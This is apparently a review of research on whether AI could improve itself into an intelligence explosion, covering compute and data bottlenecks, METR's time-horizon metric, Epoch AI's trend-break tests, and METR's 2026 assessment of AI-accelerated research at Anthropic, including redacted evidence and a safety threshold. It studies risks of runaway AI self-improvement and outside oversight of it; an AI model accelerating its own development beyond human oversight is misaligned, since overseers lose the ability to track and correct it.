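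In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between researchers and chips as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. An explosion is still possible in the version of their model where small experiments remain useful, but in the version where useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, chips limit research and software alone can't produce one.

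Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which supports the more permissive version. But some methods work well only at large scale, and small tests would not reveal them. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve this problem. If an improvement halves the computing power needed for a given test but also makes the best model equivalent to one twice as large, a test scaled in proportion to that model needs as much computing power as before.

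Counting computing power also changes the estimates of *r*. Ho and Whitfill's calculation from AI companies' own inputs uses annual growth of about 3.7-fold in computing power, 2.3-fold in staff and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research, the return on all inputs is about 0.96. If only the number of researchers can grow, the return is a third of that, or about 0.3. This is the strongest quantitative reason to doubt that *r* would be above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, though the two-thirds weight is an assumption.

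A shortage of computing power for training could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, efficiency stops mattering once it exceeds the amount of computing power available for training, so AI that kept finding better algorithms would have to wait for more chips to use them. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different ones.

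### Data

Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. This works because a computer can check the answers quickly, whereas checking an answer in biology may take months of laboratory work.

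AI research is closer to coding than to biology, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. The feedback loop could therefore speed up AI research before it speeds up much else. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, without a matching acceleration in the broad capabilities that matter for economic output.

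Researchers also disagree about how much of the past progress credited to algorithms came from better data. If that gain came mostly from filtering out bad training text, developers can't repeat much of it. If it came from designing better practice problems, AI systems may be able to take over that work and do more of it.

### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that AI can't do would limit research just as waiting time limited the faster chip engineers. In Thorstad's example, making nine tenths of the work instantaneous makes the whole at most ten times faster. People still do some of the work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

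A tenfold limit would still allow an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of advances in months, because ten years of progress would take one year. It would rule out the much larger growth that Thorstad mainly argues against. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks, reaching a hundredfold if AI does 99 percent of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can, in principle, overcome such bottlenecks, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

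Bottlenecks can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A further tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, so overall efficiency can never quite double. Someone who measured the rapid acceleration during the first improvement could extrapolate it just before it ended. AI is likely to help most at first with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

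Another feedback loop runs through revenue and doesn't depend on better algorithms. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop alone could be self-sustaining under the right elasticities. But it would be slower than a loop that runs only through software, because people have to build factories and power plants.

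### Training time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if researchers benefited from every discovery immediately. In practice, a developer may have to finish training a new model before that model can help with the next one, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the generation time. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. This is because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

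Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the example with *r* = 1.5, suppose researchers can use their discoveries only at the end of each three-month round. After two years, efficiency is 21 times its starting level instead of 188 times. A thousandfold gain takes a little over three years instead of 26 months. Even so, efficiency more than triples in the last of those rounds.

Developers could also shorten the rounds. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round could take less time than the last. But a developer who uses a doubling in efficiency to halve training time can't also use it to train a more capable model. Improving an existing model through extra training takes less time than starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement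 that allows. Ord expects the time per round to reach some minimum, which would end the most explosive phase.

### How large an explosion?

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a very strong claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also points to physical limits, such as the size of transistors, which in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New factories also cost billions of dollars.

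Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply in *Rebooting the singularity* that a weaker version of the hypothesis is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This seems right, because limits on chips don't directly limit software, and progress could stop well short of Thorstad's target but still fit several years' worth of advances into one year.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put about a 60 percent chance on software alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance on it compressing more than ten. Their simulations used the assumption that algorithms could become a million to ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching their limits, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. If the limit is below ten years of progress, software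 alone cannot produce more than ten years of progress whatever the other parameters are, so the 20 percent estimate depends partly on this assumed range.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the standard chess rating scale multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad asked for a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and METR published one, the time horizon, in 2025.

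The feedback models can be used without settling which scale measures intelligence. If Cunningham and colleagues replaced the ECI with a different scale, the capability response and the effort response would change in opposite directions, and their product would stay the same. The models' results depend on how much research effort a doubling of efficiency makes possible.

It is less clear whether more copies would produce proportionally more research. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a critic argued that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that five chatbots don't produce ideas five times as good as one. A co-author replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that hires more people has to accept less talented ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn a different specialty. The critic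 accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink. In the models, the question is whether a thousand copies count as a thousand researchers or many fewer. Ord argues that a model of more and cheaper researchers describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Because AI systems could also become better researchers, he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

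### Parameters from before automation

All these models take their parameters from the past. They are more useful than extending a curve, because a forecaster can change one link and work out what follows. But by the logic of the Lucas critique, a parameter measured while people did the research may change when AI does it. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by comparing an average person with Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer. A single case from the start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to be made, is weak evidence about later rounds of improvement.

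Some parameters are more likely to change than others. The capability response may be fairly stable, because ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computing power over many orders of magnitude. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this response from increases in computing power and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect.

The effort response changes whenever AI takes over another kind of task, so its average over the past two years is a poor guide to the next two. Duplication could also get much worse, since no field has ever grown from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. *r* may fall if computing power grows more slowly than it did during the period the estimates cover. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a more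 capable AI may have ideas that no number of weaker AIs would.

The extent to which researchers can replace experiments with thought may change most of all. Companies chose their current mix of researchers and chips when researchers were scarce and expensive. With millions of cheap researchers, they might plan each experiment far more carefully or look for methods that need fewer experiments. Past budgets can't show how well that would work, because no company has had a reason to try it on that scale.

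AI companies have much of the information needed to improve these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each is growing
- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how well AI performs alone on real training problems

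Spending figures would help estimate the return to research, and data on AI's contributions would help estimate the effort response. Neither would show what happens when labour becomes abundant and computing power does not. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. A company could also vary the number of AI researchers on a project far more widely than the number of human researchers, which would test the part of the range where the models disagree.

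## Measured AI progress, and who foresaw its acceleration

AI companies hold most of the data needed to model self-improvement, and in the autumn of 2026 METR, an outside organization, got a close look at Anthropic's. After 11 weeks at the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Few forecasters had expected this so soon. But AI progress had already sped up once, around the end of 2024, and new training methods were a more likely cause of that speedup than AI's help with research.

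### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in a 2025 paper. METR tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks in fields such as programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips.

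No single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, including a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

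GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. If the seven-month trend continued, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

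The seven-month trend soon turned out to be too slow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes would have given 2 hours and 24 minutes. Doubling every three to five months would have given between 3 hours 25 minutes and 7 hours 52 minutes, so extrapolating from six recent models was more accurate than using the full six years of data.

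In January 2026 METR published a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace in the new data at a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. The new tasks can't explain all of the speedup, because Opus 4.5 had already beaten the old trend on the old tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. From there, month-long tasks were about 13 months away at the new pace and 27 months away at the old one. Both dates are earlier than METR's original range.

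These numbers get less certain as models improve, because METR has few very long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. One extra success changes the success rate on these tasks by 7 percentage points when there are 14 of them, and by 3 when there are 31. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

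A model with a 12-hour horizon can't simply take over a day and a half of someone's job. The horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Most of the tasks are also software problems with a clear test of success, while ordinary work is messier. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

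### Epoch AI's test for a trend break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A third was a line that could bend once, at whichever date fitted best. The other five became steeper over time, and the steepest was a hyperbola.

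A curve that can bend will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared how well each predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time, until it had used all the data. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which corrected for companies now releasing models more often, since that can look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

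On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best forecasts came from the two separate lines, which jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as steeply. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. This matters a great deal for longer forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new, faster pace, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up.

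The best curve also depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, so nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024, before reasoning models existed.

The trend break doesn't show that AI had started to improve itself. Within a few months, developers began letting models use much more computing power per answer, expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers), and taught models to reason in writing. Any of these changes could raise scores without AI doing any research.

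WeirdML V2, the only measure that did not accelerate, fits this explanation. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 is weak evidence, though, because its data include only about a year of models from before the change.

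If reinforcement learning caused the break, the faster pace might not last. Developers started by using very little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can't grow faster than the total for long. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but at Anthropic, progress had sped up further by October 2026.

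### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

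The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with their growth before then. The result was a 1.9-fold speed-up, so Anthropic made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. Other ways of measuring gave different answers:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
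| METR's main measurement | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The 1.4 is the hardest figure here to explain. METR offers two explanations for why Anthropic appears to have sped up more than the field as a whole. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would make the 1.9 too high.

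Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Before them, the clearest sign of faster progress was Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was back near the trend. The internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress hadn't changed, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who saw only the public models could still argue this.

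The AECI has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further gains. Anthropic based Opus 4.8's score on only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier models, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani's news report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, adds that the acceleration may be limited to such well-specified tasks.

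METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints these reasons in German.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI caused only half of the increase, it would have been about 1.45 times.

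METR is confident that training computing power did not grow faster than before, and the estimate depends partly on ruling out that cause. Progress from other sources must then have sped up by more than the total did. For example, if growth in computing power used to supply half of each year's progress and still supplies the same amount, progress from everything else has to rise 2.8-fold for the total to rise 1.9-fold.

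Even if computing power is ruled out, better data, more staff and new training methods could also have contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share.

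METR judged that interviews and surveys at Anthropic were consistent with a doubling but did not establish one. In informal polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

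Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would need to work for AI progress to double. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times as fast, and puts the figure in a model from the AI Futures Project at about eight. The one-third weight on labour used earlier for Cunningham and colleagues' model also gives eight, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the gain it was then seeing, which Redwood Research translates into researchers working roughly 40 times as fast.

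Anthropic's estimate now looks much too high. If AI caused most of the speed-up, it nearly doubled progress when employees reported a 12-fold gain, which was probably an overestimate.

Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

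The disagreement is about the work that surrounds coding. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every line still needs as much planning and checking as before. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only twice as much of it. An eightfold increase means they now do far less other work per line. Perhaps code is now so quick to write that it replaces some of that work. Or perhaps much of the extra code is for ideas that fail, in which case research speeds up much less than code output does.

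People still lead the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR's study is hard to check because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would largely need those numbers to judge whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

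In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that even its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the evidence.

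Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic had already assessed these risks in a February 2026 report. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

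In August, in the public version of its next report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

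METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

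The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's later interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that depended on measuring a doubling could give opposite results on the same facts.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is a forecast. Forecasting has an advantage, because a company that waits for a clear measurement may need another year of models to get one. But Anthropic's expectations depend on the same internal data that it removed from METR's report, so outsiders can't judge how good the forecast is.

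### Who expected it?

Extending Anthropic's trend in October 2025 would have given a forecast of one year's worth of progress over the next year, but Anthropic made almost two years' worth. Many people who reasoned about causes did little better. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

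METR knew about the feedback loop. Its 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. But METR considered a marked acceleration at Anthropic unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Some other input would have to grow very fast to overcome both, and AI labour may have been that input.

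Low forecasts were reasonable at the beginning of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that AI made research engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing. If labour has a one-third weight, engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up research by only about 17 percent, close to the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's upper figure is also still possible, since METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3.

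The best-known forecast of faster progress was AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In it, AI automates AI research within a few years. According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up that METR measured came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The comparison is loose, because AI 2027 tracks how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, while METR measured benchmark scores, which also depend on computing power. Still, AI 2027 correctly predicted the direction of the change, its rough date and apparently its cause. It is one success among many published forecasts, some of which were likely to come close by chance.

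Employees' estimates had pointed to even faster progress. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on an earlier Anthropic report, in which heavy users of AI said that it typically doubled their productivity. Wijk observed that if such numbers were accurate, even AI 2027 would be too cautious, but he suspected that they were inflated. METR's later view of the staff polls suggests that he was right. Progress still sped up, so a forecaster would have been wrong to dismiss the acceleration because the surveys were unreliable.

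In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged after Mythos that it was too early to say whether an acceleration had begun. One trend he examined was the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company sped up. Hanson's sums of exponential curves accelerate for the same reason.

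Todd could not have had the information he needed in the spring. The models whose scores settled the question were still in training, and those scores remained private until November. Castle and colleagues say that to forecast a break, a forecaster must have the relevant information in time, and Anthropic's researchers met this condition months before anyone else did.

Forecasts of what comes next still differ widely. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in which AI automates 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. After METR's report, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The five-year gap exists partly because Todd had months more data, and partly because Kwa used a causal model while Todd extrapolated a trend.

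### From a doubled rate to an explosion

Two years of progress in one year is well short of an intelligence explosion. But it shows that the pace of progress can change greatly without a matching change in the growth of computing power. It is also hard to argue that AI's help with research has no noticeable effect on progress, unless METR is badly wrong about the cause.

A doubled rate doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's spending on AI and its supply of chips were still growing during the study. A direct test of the loop would check whether progress kept speeding up after those inputs levelled off, but no leading company has let them level off.

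METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk of further acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it is not confident in its current view.

Later measurements could help show whether the speed-up is levelling off or compounding. Suppose progress levels off in one future, running at 1.9 times the old rate in the first year, 2.2 in the second and 2.3 in the third. In another, the rate multiplies by 1.9 every year, reaching 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 times the old rate. If each measurement is as uncertain as METR's first one, the intervals for the two futures still overlap in the second year, at around three times the old rate, and separate clearly only in the third. By the end of that year, the second future would have had more than 12 years'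 worth of progress at the old rate.
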